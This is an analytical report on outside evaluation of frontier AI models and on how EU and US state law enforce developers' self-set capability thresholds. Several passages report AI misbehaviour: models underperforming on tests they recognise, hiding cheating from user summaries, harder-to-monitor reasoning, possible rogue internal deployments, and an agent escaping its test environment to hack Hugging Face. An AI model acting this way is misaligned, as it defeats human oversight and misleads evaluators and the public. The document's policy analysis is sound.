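A dangerous model can pass a test by recognising it and underperforming, and an outside assessor who reports the pass may give the public false assurance. Suppose that one in five models has a dangerous capability, that a test detects it nine times in ten when the model performs at full ability, and that harmless models always pass. A model that passes has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous models underperform and so always pass, that chance rises to 12%.

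Repeating the test barely helps if dangerous models hide what they can do, so the assessor needs a different kind of evidence. If no model hides its capabilities, a second pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 2.4% to about 0.25%. If half of the dangerous models hide theirs, the chance falls only from 12% to 11%, because a model that hid the capability the first time will probably do so again.

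One source of evidence is the model's written reasoning. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system review the model's reasoning, and the review helped METR decide that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Forkast reported that in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, monitors that saw only the model's actions were significantly less reliable than monitors that used its reasoning, and that the model's summaries for users often left out cheating that it had described as cheating in its reasoning.

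Evidence from a model's reasoning is valuable only while that reasoning reflects what the model is doing. GPT-5.6 Sol's visible misbehaviour partly reassured METR, because OpenAI had caught it and had avoided training the model in ways that would encourage it to conceal its intentions. METR said it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to evade detection. It thinks that testing a finished model shortly before release cannot show whether the model is safe or only good at avoiding the monitors. Assessors would need deep access to the company's internal systems to find out.

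### Assessors inside the company

METR tried a broader approach between 16 February and 16 March 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information on how staff used and monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly could have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly resistant to shutdown. A test tied to a public release could miss this danger, because it comes from models that staff are already using.

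In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators with employee-like access to verify that it was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave the six employees company equipment and workspace. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October.

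The terms of publication have varied widely from one METR assessment to another.

| METR's assessment | What the company provided | What the company could do before publication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The model, a "railfree" version, raw reasoning and questionnaire answers | Review the post, and block conclusions that depended on private information |
| Four-company pilot | The most capable internal models, raw reasoning and information on their use | Withdraw silently before approving any disclosure, and redact its own information |
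| Research at Anthropic | Internal data and about 15 interviews over eleven weeks | Redact private information, though METR could say that it had done so |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked under stricter terms. They saw only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic neither vetoed it nor asked for redactions. But a veto right matters even if it is never used, because the public would not see a review the company had stopped. The silent exit from the four-company pilot has the same drawback. If companies with embarrassing results leave, the published reports make the industry look safer than it is.

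Anthropic used its right to redact the research assessment, removing most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and say how far they depended on the redacted evidence. This is a reasonable compromise between secrecy and accountability, but it means readers have to trust METR on the most important part of the argument. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report, and suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the rest.

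### The external-evaluator rule in the EU Code

In the European Union, developers show that they comply with the AI Act partly through outside testing. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text that supports the Act, requires signatories to test models with systemic risk themselves and to appoint adequately qualified independent external evaluators to test them as well.

A developer must use an outside evaluator unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. In the second case, the developer must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

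The first exception saves effort on minor updates but can pass on a mistake, like Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1. The second is reasonable while there are few evaluators, but it gives a developer that wants to avoid scrutiny a reason to be overly selective about evaluators, particularly if nobody has defined "qualified".

The AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models for the European Commission, is working on a definition of a qualified independent evaluator. On 15 July 2026 it presented a proposed scoring system to experts from 19 organisations, according to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October. The system would score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. They should know the field in question, be skilled at testing for systemic risks, and be free from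 the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants responded positively but asked for clarification, including on how to score financial and managerial independence. If the Office published its scores, developers would find it harder to claim that no suitable evaluator was available.

The Office has since turned to embedded evaluation. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November, it invited proposals for a workshop in January 2027. Its questions include whether evaluators should see training data, logs and models that only staff use, and on what grounds a developer may redact or delay a report. It also asks whether evaluators should rotate between companies or wait before taking another job. These questions cover most of what METR has had to negotiate with one company at a time.

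### Who accredits, pays and protects the assessors

An accredited auditor is one a public body has approved against published criteria. The AI Office's scoring system is a step towards accreditation, and in its November call the office asks whether a regulator should grade embedded evaluators and publish the grades. Accreditation would help most with independence, which companies and evaluators now largely define for themselves.

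SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR lacks the independence and staffing to check the company. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. METR did say that Anthropic might already have crossed a threshold when the company had not said so, which is some evidence against the stronger version of this criticism. But financial auditors have to follow rules on conflicts of interest even if their conclusions seem fair, and accreditation could impose similar rules on AI assessors.

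An evaluator that wants to keep a large contract has a reason not to upset the client. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, an average of at least $200 million a year each. METR, by comparison, raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Pooled funding would weaken the evaluator's incentive to please the client, especially if a regulator chose which evaluator went to which company.

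An assessor that refuses a company's money can still depend on the company. METR runs on donations and takes no funding from AI companies, but it uses substantial amounts of free computing from them and needs their permission for access. METR has admitted that this dependence affected its four-company pilot. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. An evaluator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about offending the company.

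Expertise is scarce too. METR's study of one question at one company took about 27 person-weeks. If nine leading developers each had four thresholds, and assessors spent that long on each threshold twice a year, the work would take nearly 40 person-years annually. METR lists about two dozen technical staff. More money could pay for more assessors, but training them takes time, and the biological thresholds need different specialists. Companies could reduce the work by agreeing on common thresholds, because assessors could then reuse their tests. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, has also stressed that assessors need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

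Each additional person with access to a model creates another possible way for it to be stolen. However, most tests do not require an assessor to hold the model's weights. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an online interface, and its team at Anthropic uses the company's own equipment. Within METR, only the researchers directly involved learn about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename (METR, 2026). These measures reduce the risk but do not eliminate it. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached any sensitive information.

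Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot send its supervisor away. METR does not claim that kind of authority, and wrote that the public should not rely on its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as formal oversight. Better tests and stricter rules on independence would make an assessor's verdict more credible, but a company that disagreed could still release the model.

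## How European Union law uses developers' own thresholds

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer models with systemic risk in the EU to assess and reduce that risk. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these companies or order a model off the EU market, which makes it harder to ignore than an outside assessor. But the Act doesn't state how much risk is too much, so in practice the Commission works largely with limits that the companies write themselves.

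### From the Act to a company's own limit

Article 55 of the Act states the duty in general terms. The details are in the 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. Its safety rules, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces as *Safety & Security Chapter*, describe one way to comply with Article 55. A company that signs the Code agrees to write a safety framework that states how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and to follow that framework.

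Signing the Code is voluntary. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and Meta as the most prominent company that did not sign. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act but not for breaking the Code. A signatory that exceeds its own limit weakens its evidence of compliance with Article 55, but the Commission still has to show that the company has broken the law.

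The drafters assumed that the safety rules would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the Act's compute threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years, and suggested that the Commission raise it or add criteria based on capabilities.

### What Measures 4.1 and 4.2 require

The Code's rules on thresholds are in Commitment 4. Measure 4.1 covers how a signatory sets and applies its limits, and Measure 4.2 covers what it does with the result.

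Under Measure 4.1, the signatory defines "systemic risk tiers" for each risk it has identified. These are capability thresholds under another name, and they have to meet three conditions:

- The company defines them by what a model can do, though it may add the model's tendencies, estimates of risk or other suitable measures.
- They are measurable.
- The model has not yet reached at least one of them.

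If "measurable" means that two people could test a model and get the same answer, many of the thresholds that Stelling and colleagues reviewed would fail. The last condition requires a company to write a higher tier once a model passes the highest existing one, but it doesn't require the new tier to be strict.

Signatories to the Code must set tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For any other risk, they can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. Some companies' own policies don't have thresholds for all four. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, has none for cyberattacks or manipulation, so to follow the Code, Anthropic must set tiers for both in whatever framework it gives the regulator.

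The signatory then describes how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It must also justify why this method ensures that the risks are acceptable. Reaching a tier does not necessarily rule out a release, because the signatory may consider a highly capable model acceptable with the right safeguards.

The decision has to include a margin of safety. The company must allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, for tests that miss some of what the model can do, and for safeguards that users get around or switch off. It should also consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. The Code says the margin must be "appropriate" but does not specify its size.

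Two companies may both follow every step of Measure 4.1 and still reach different decisions about models with the same test result. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one company considers a model unacceptable if, with its present safeguards, it raises novices' success at a weapons task by 30 percentage points. The company's past tests have understated models' abilities by up to five points, and it expects new tools to add five more after release, so it acts at 20 points. A second company starts from 50, subtracts the same margin and acts at 40. If each has a model that adds 25 points, the first company must address the risk before release, while the second can release its model as it is.

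Under Measure 4.2, signatories will "only proceed" with developing, marketing or using a model if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, signatories must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add safeguards, and repeat the whole assessment. They can continue once they find the risks acceptable.

Measure 4.2 of the Code is close to the general promise to pause that Anthropic dropped from its own policy in February 2026. Anthropic signed the Code, so it is still committed to a version of that promise in Europe, and the measure has no exception for what competitors do. A company could try to include competitors' behaviour in its definition of acceptable risk, but it would then have to justify that definition to the AI Office.

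### What the AI Office receives and what the public sees

Signatories report to the AI Office in two documents. The framework covers all of a company's models, and a Model Report applies the framework to a particular model.

| | Framework | Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| What it contains about thresholds | The tiers and the reasons for them; the safeguards each tier would require; estimates of when the company will have a model past the highest tier it has reached | Why the risks are acceptable, including the margin; what would undermine that conclusion; how the company decided to proceed; test results, and the risk with and without safeguards |
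| When the AI Office gets it | Within five business days of the company's final approval, without redactions | By the day of release, with redactions only where national security law requires them |
| What the public gets | A summary, if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | A summary, on the same condition |

The framework also sets out who inside the company is responsible for risk. The Commission has published detailed advice on this in *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

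The Model Report should let the AI Office check some of the company's reasoning for itself. For each relevant test, the company must include at least five randomly chosen examples of what testers asked and how the model answered, and supply more on request. The company must also state in advance what would make its conclusions no longer hold. In a Model Report for Mythos 5.2, for example, Anthropic should state that its finding on new weapons would no longer hold if users found a way round the model's poor judgement about which plans would work. Anthropic would then have to update the report. Serious incidents and near misses can also require an update, and a company must generally update the reports for its most capable models every six months.

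These rules do not require the AI Office to approve a model before release. The office receives the Model Report by the day the model goes on sale. If it believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may submit only an interim version by then and the full report up to 15 business days later. Unless the office has followed the model during development, it will probably find any serious flaw in the report's argument only after people have started using the model.

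The public sees much less, because companies can remove details that would help attackers or reveal sensitive commercial information, and they need not publish a summary for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. The Seoul commitments were stricter about publication. Mistral signed both texts and had not published a framework by June 2026, but it could have given one to the AI Office in private. The office, unlike researchers and rival companies, could then notice if Mistral weakened its limits.

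### The powers behind the Code

The AI Office began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Companies generally have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026).

| Article of the Act | What the Commission can do | How it could use this on a threshold |
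|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Ask for the evidence that a model is below the company's limit |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, with access through an online interface or to source code | Run the tests again or appoint independent experts to do so |
| 93 | Require the company to comply or reduce the risk; restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Keep a model off the EU market until the risk is lower |
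| 101 | Fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Punish a company whose failure to control the risk breaks the Act |

The percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million. Christoph puts that maximum at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. A company can also be fined without having taken excessive risk. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own". A company therefore risks a fine if it misreports a test result to appear below its limit.

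The powers are meant to escalate. The office can evaluate a model itself if the documents are insufficient, or if the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts, warns of a systemic risk. Before ordering corrective measures, it can open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers commitments that would address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

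Binding commitments could give a company's own threshold legal force. A company under investigation might offer not to release any model above a certain tier without specified safeguards. If the Commission accepted the offer, the company could presumably no longer loosen the threshold just by publishing a new version of its framework, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done with theirs.

### Could the AI Office reject a limit as too lax?

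In the example above, one company acts at 20 points of uplift and the other at 40. The AI Office could clearly object if the second company released a model with 45 points of uplift without doing anything about the risk. It is less clear whether the office could tell the company that 40 is the wrong limit.

The Code gives the AI Office some grounds for rejecting a company's tiers. Tiers must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose", and the framework must be state of the art. A company that set its only biological tier at a level no foreseeable model could reach would fail both tests. Companies must also justify their limits, so the office can reject a poor justification without proposing a number of its own.

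The Act provides a second route, because the duty to reduce systemic risk applies whatever a company's framework says. According to Christoph, Article 93 lets the office require measures when it finds either non-compliance or a serious systemic risk. The office could therefore demand better safeguards for a model well below the company's own threshold.

Both routes become difficult when the limit is debatable rather than absurd. To show that 40 points is too many, the office would need evidence of how much harm a model at 39 would cause, and such estimates are still very poor. It could point out that other signatories act at 20, which would put pressure on a single lax company but would not help if the whole industry loosened its limits together. The glossary even defines "best practice" as what providers accept among themselves. "State of the art" also includes the forefront of research,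 so the office could cite proposals like the 25-point limit from Raman and colleagues. But a company could fairly reply that they chose that figure without calculating the risk.

The AI Office can probably reject an unreasonable limit, but it would struggle to choose between reasonable ones. It has not publicly tried to do either.

### Results that are hard to compare

The AI Office lacks the evidence it needs to compare companies on biological risk. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, found that companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. For example, the baseline in Anthropic's trials is people with only the internet, while OpenAI's threshold uses the tools available in 2021. Even if both companies report honestly, the office can't easily tell which has accepted more risk.

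The report identifies two other gaps. Companies have focused on testing the versions they release to everyone and paid less consistent attention to trusted-access programmes, in which selected users may get a model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's offer of Mythos 5.2 to biomedical organisations is one such programme. The AI Office also has little insight into how companies monitor and respond to new findings about biological risk, before or after release.

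GovAI makes nine recommendations, including that companies report uplift in a standard format and match each capability threshold with a named response. Companies would still set their own thresholds under these two recommendations. But if they all measured uplift in the same way, the AI Office could see, for example, that one company acts at 20 points and another at 40, and could ask the second to explain the difference. Some of the recommendations would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

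Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the problem goes beyond reporting formats. In her view, the office has little power over the definitions it enforces, because companies decide for themselves what counts as safe, which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing. The Code requires companies to justify their criteria but leaves them considerable freedom to decide what justification is adequate.

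Her examples show how a value judgement can pass for a technical detail. When GPT-6 Astra refused a task in OpenAI's capability tests, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This makes OpenAI less likely to miss a dangerous capability and more likely to report one the model lacks. That seems the right way to err, but another company could count refusals as failures, which would make the same model appear further below the threshold. OpenAI also released the model even though its reasoning had become harder to monitor. It treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard, and better tests alone could not have determined whether that was good enough.

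Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where such judgements are unavoidable, and that each company state what it decided at each point and why. The office would not prescribe the answers. This would be easier than setting a common limit, and it would expose unusual choices. However, a company could fully disclose a lax choice and still keep it.

### Why a self-chosen limit can still be useful

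Koessler and colleagues argue that even a limit a company chose for itself guards against motivated reasoning when it decides whether to release a model. The Code and the Act add consequences. Suppose the company with the 20-point limit learns a week before a launch that its new model adds 25 points. Its managers have to add safeguards, change the limit and explain why, or conceal the result and risk a fine.

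This arrangement also makes the AI Office's job easier. A competent tester can usually determine whether a model exceeds a 20-point limit, but nobody can say with much confidence whether 20 points is the right limit. This is a considerable advantage for an office whose AI safety unit had just over 40 people, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

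Several of the Code's rules support this defence. A signatory must approve its framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market. It must log what changed in each later version of the framework and why. At least once every 12 months after a release, it must review the framework and record every instance in which it did not follow the framework, with the reasons.

The rule on later versions is the weak point. The two-week deadline clearly applies to the first framework, but the text is unclear on whether it also applies to changes. If it doesn't, a company could loosen a tier the day before a release and inform the AI Office several days after the release. Even a strict two-week deadline would do little to prevent late changes like the one Anthropic made to its new-weapons threshold before releasing Mythos 5. A revised Code could allow looser tiers only for models whose training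 has not yet begun.

The defence also depends on companies choosing their limits in good faith. A company that knows the AI Office will hold it to its limit has a reason to set a high one. Requiring tiers to be measurable makes a limit clearer but does not make it stricter.

### Companies that have not signed

A company that has not signed the Code has the same duties under the Act but must show in some other way that it meets them. The Commission has said that it will place more trust in signatories, and that other companies can expect to receive more requests for information and have to give more detailed answers. According to GovAI, the Commission also uses the Code to help judge the alternative a non-signatory adopts.

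A non-signatory therefore does not have to write tiers in the form Measure 4.1 prescribes. The AI Office could ask Meta, for example, to show that its outcome-based thresholds are as effective at controlling risk as capability tiers would be. If a company had no thresholds at all, the office would have no prior promise to check and would have to assess the risk itself, which is harder. The additional requests make not signing less attractive, but they also take up the office's time.

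### The first requests for information

Before its powers took effect, the Commission was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about hacking incidents involving their models, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* on 31 July.

On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the contents in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much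 access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

The topics she listed did not include the level of risk a company considers acceptable. The extra questions may have covered it, since Article 55 is about assessing and reducing risk. But the public account suggests that the office first looked at whether companies have precautions in place, which is easier to check than whether their limits are strict enough.

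The requests went mainly to companies that were not already in close contact with the AI Office. Companies that did not reply could expect a second request before any fine. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September the Commission refused to say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a request. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

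In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The investigation covers break-ins by an Anthropic model during testing and an incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face.

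Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research means the Commission has no authority over such tests. The Code is broader, because Measure 4.2 covers developing and using a model as well as marketing it. But if the lawyers are right, the AI Office may be unable to hold signatories to their commitments on development and use, and a company's thresholds would be enforceable only once it releases a model.

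In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and precautions (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions relate more closely to the companies' thresholds, because under the Code a serious incident can oblige a signatory to reconsider whether a model's risk is acceptable.

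As of early December, the Commission has not announced a fine or removed a model from the market under these powers. By October, critics had complained about the pace of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Three campaign groups and researchers including Stuart Russell have since signed an open letter urging EU leaders to support the full range of measures, up to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims, such as those about test results, because the most demanding duties now depend on what companies declare about themselves.

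Four months is too short a time to conclude that the Commission will not use its stronger powers. Christoph points out that when the Commission gained similar powers over large online platforms in 2023, it opened proceedings against X within months but fined nobody in the first year. Ordering an American model off the market would also have political consequences. President Trump threatened the EU with tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under a different law.

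## How California, New York and Illinois use published thresholds

A 2025 California statute requires the largest developers to comply with their own safety frameworks, so a developer that exceeds its own limit may be breaking the law, which is not necessarily the case in the EU. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. All three states let developers set their own thresholds.

### From a duty to publish to a duty to comply

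California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), took effect in January 2026. The act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model must report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But only a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must have a framework. A start-up could therefore train a very dangerous model without having to set any thresholds. The legislature acknowledged this gap in the statute's findings and left it for future laws.

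A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, which has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects. Several concern thresholds:

- how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
- how it applies safeguards based on the results
- how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
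- how it uses outsiders to assess the risk and the safeguards

SB 53 requires a developer to follow its framework as well as publish it, and failure to comply is a violation in itself. The developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a new model.

A California State Assembly committee analysis from the summer of 2025 describes an earlier draft, with amendments that would have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded a threshold and document what they did about it. The final text does not expressly require a summary of the results to reveal this, though one normally would.

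### What counts as a catastrophe

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes help that consists of information already available elsewhere, and property damage does not include a fall in share prices.

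SB 53 specifies how severe a harm must be but not how likely. One developer could set its capability thresholds to keep the yearly chance of such a disaster below one in 10,000, and another could accept one in 100. Both could comply with the law unless a court decided that "material" implies a particular probability.

The definition also omits some of the harms that companies' own thresholds cover. If criminals used a model to carry out 1,000 separate attacks costing $2 million each, the damage would total $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the limit. The part on cyberattacks also seems to exclude attacks that people direct using the model as a tool.

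### What the attorney general would have to prove

Only California's attorney general can enforce these duties, by suing for a civil penalty. Suppose a developer's framework rules out releasing any model that raises novices' success at a weapons task by 20 percentage points or more, unless a particular filter is in place (the figures are invented). The company then releases a model that adds 25 points, without the filter. The attorney general would have to show that:

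1. the law covers the company and the model
2. the promise was in the framework that applied on the day of release
3. the model had reached the threshold, as the framework defines it
4. the filter was missing

The attorney general would not have to prove that anyone was hurt or that a catastrophe had become likely. SB 53's defence for statements made reasonably and in good faith applies only to the ban on false or misleading statements. Read literally, the law could still hold a company liable for failing to comply with its own framework, even if the company had honestly misread it.

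Real frameworks would make the third and fourth points much harder to prove. Anthropic's policy requires it to discuss whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold, so a mistaken belief would not by itself breach the policy. The attorney general would have to show that staff skipped a required step or that the company misled the public about its conclusion. OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk would be similarly hard to enforce, because a court would have to second-guess a judgement that the framework leaves to the company.

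Even the second point could be contested. A developer can change its framework at any time and has 30 days to publish a material change with a justification. It might loosen a threshold the day before a release and argue that the new version applied, even though nobody outside the company had seen it. A company may also have more than one document that could count as its legal framework, as OpenAI does with its Preparedness Framework and the separate framework it published in 2026.

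The law helps the attorney general find evidence. Companies must keep the unredacted versions of the documents they publish, for five years, and they can't retaliate if an employee responsible for managing these risks reports a violation. Large developers must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the framework duty covers, whereas the EU's maximum is at least €15 million. The statute doesn't define what counts as a single violation, so a long breach might bring several penalties. It also doesn't expressly give the attorney general power to block or recall a model.

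### New York and Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have largely followed it.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois: Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; framework duty for developers with revenue above $500 million | The same kind of models, if developed, deployed or operating in New York; large developers also defined by revenue | The same limits on computation and revenue as California |
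| Threshold duty | Publish and follow a framework that describes how the developer defines and assesses thresholds | Publish a framework that explains the developer's approach to thresholds for catastrophic risk | The same as California |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million |
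| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally a stricter bill. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, it would have required large developers to implement "appropriate" safeguards against an "unreasonable" risk of disasters that killed more than 100 people or did over $1 billion of damage. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed such a risk. A court could then have made its own judgment of the danger, regardless of what the company's framework allowed.

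The final law does not appear to include that bar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls the change a substantial overhaul. According to its title on BillTrack50 (2026), the amending bill repealed parts of the original. It also replaced much of the text with California's, which contains no such bar. The main duties listed in MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* are safety plans, transparency reports and incident reports.

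New York did keep rulemaking authority, which California lacks. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will hold it. Depending on how far that authority extends, the office might be able to specify what counts as a usable threshold without new legislation.

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. California had dropped a plan to require audits starting in 2030 to meet opponents' concerns, according to a later California State Assembly analysis. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor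 can see unredacted documents and must report whether the developer substantially complied with the law, explain any material departures from it, and recommend improvements. The developer then publishes a redacted copy of the report.

Such an audit could supply much of the proof the attorney general needs. If the auditor finds that a company released a model without a promised safeguard, the state can start from that finding instead of reconstructing the company's decision. But the law entitles the attorney general only to a redacted version of the report. The auditor also checks the company against the company's own framework, which may set a lax threshold.

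Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have effectively set a national standard, because developers will operate their models in all three. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that the states' most demanding proposals failed, while those that mirrored industry practice became law. This helps explain why the laws require companies to keep their commitments but don't specify what those commitments must be.

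### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had treated as reaching its High threshold for cybersecurity. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, the group claimed that OpenAI lacked the safeguards its framework required at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities.

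OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) supports part of the complaint. The company had added protections against misuse by customers, including refusals, real-time monitoring and limits on access, but the disputed safeguards concerned what the model might do when OpenAI's own staff used it. OpenAI had monitored internal use for five months, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against the risks of internal deployment. The main dispute was therefore whether the framework required such safeguards for this model.

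OpenAI said it did not. In the system card, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and conceded that readers might think a High rating for cybersecurity was enough to require the safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only when a High cybersecurity capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, based on indirect tests and expert judgement, but admitted it had no robust test for it.

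The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked this autonomy, since an earlier, less capable model already led the rankings for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, found the wording unambiguous and objected that OpenAI had not followed its plan or updated it before the release. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law.

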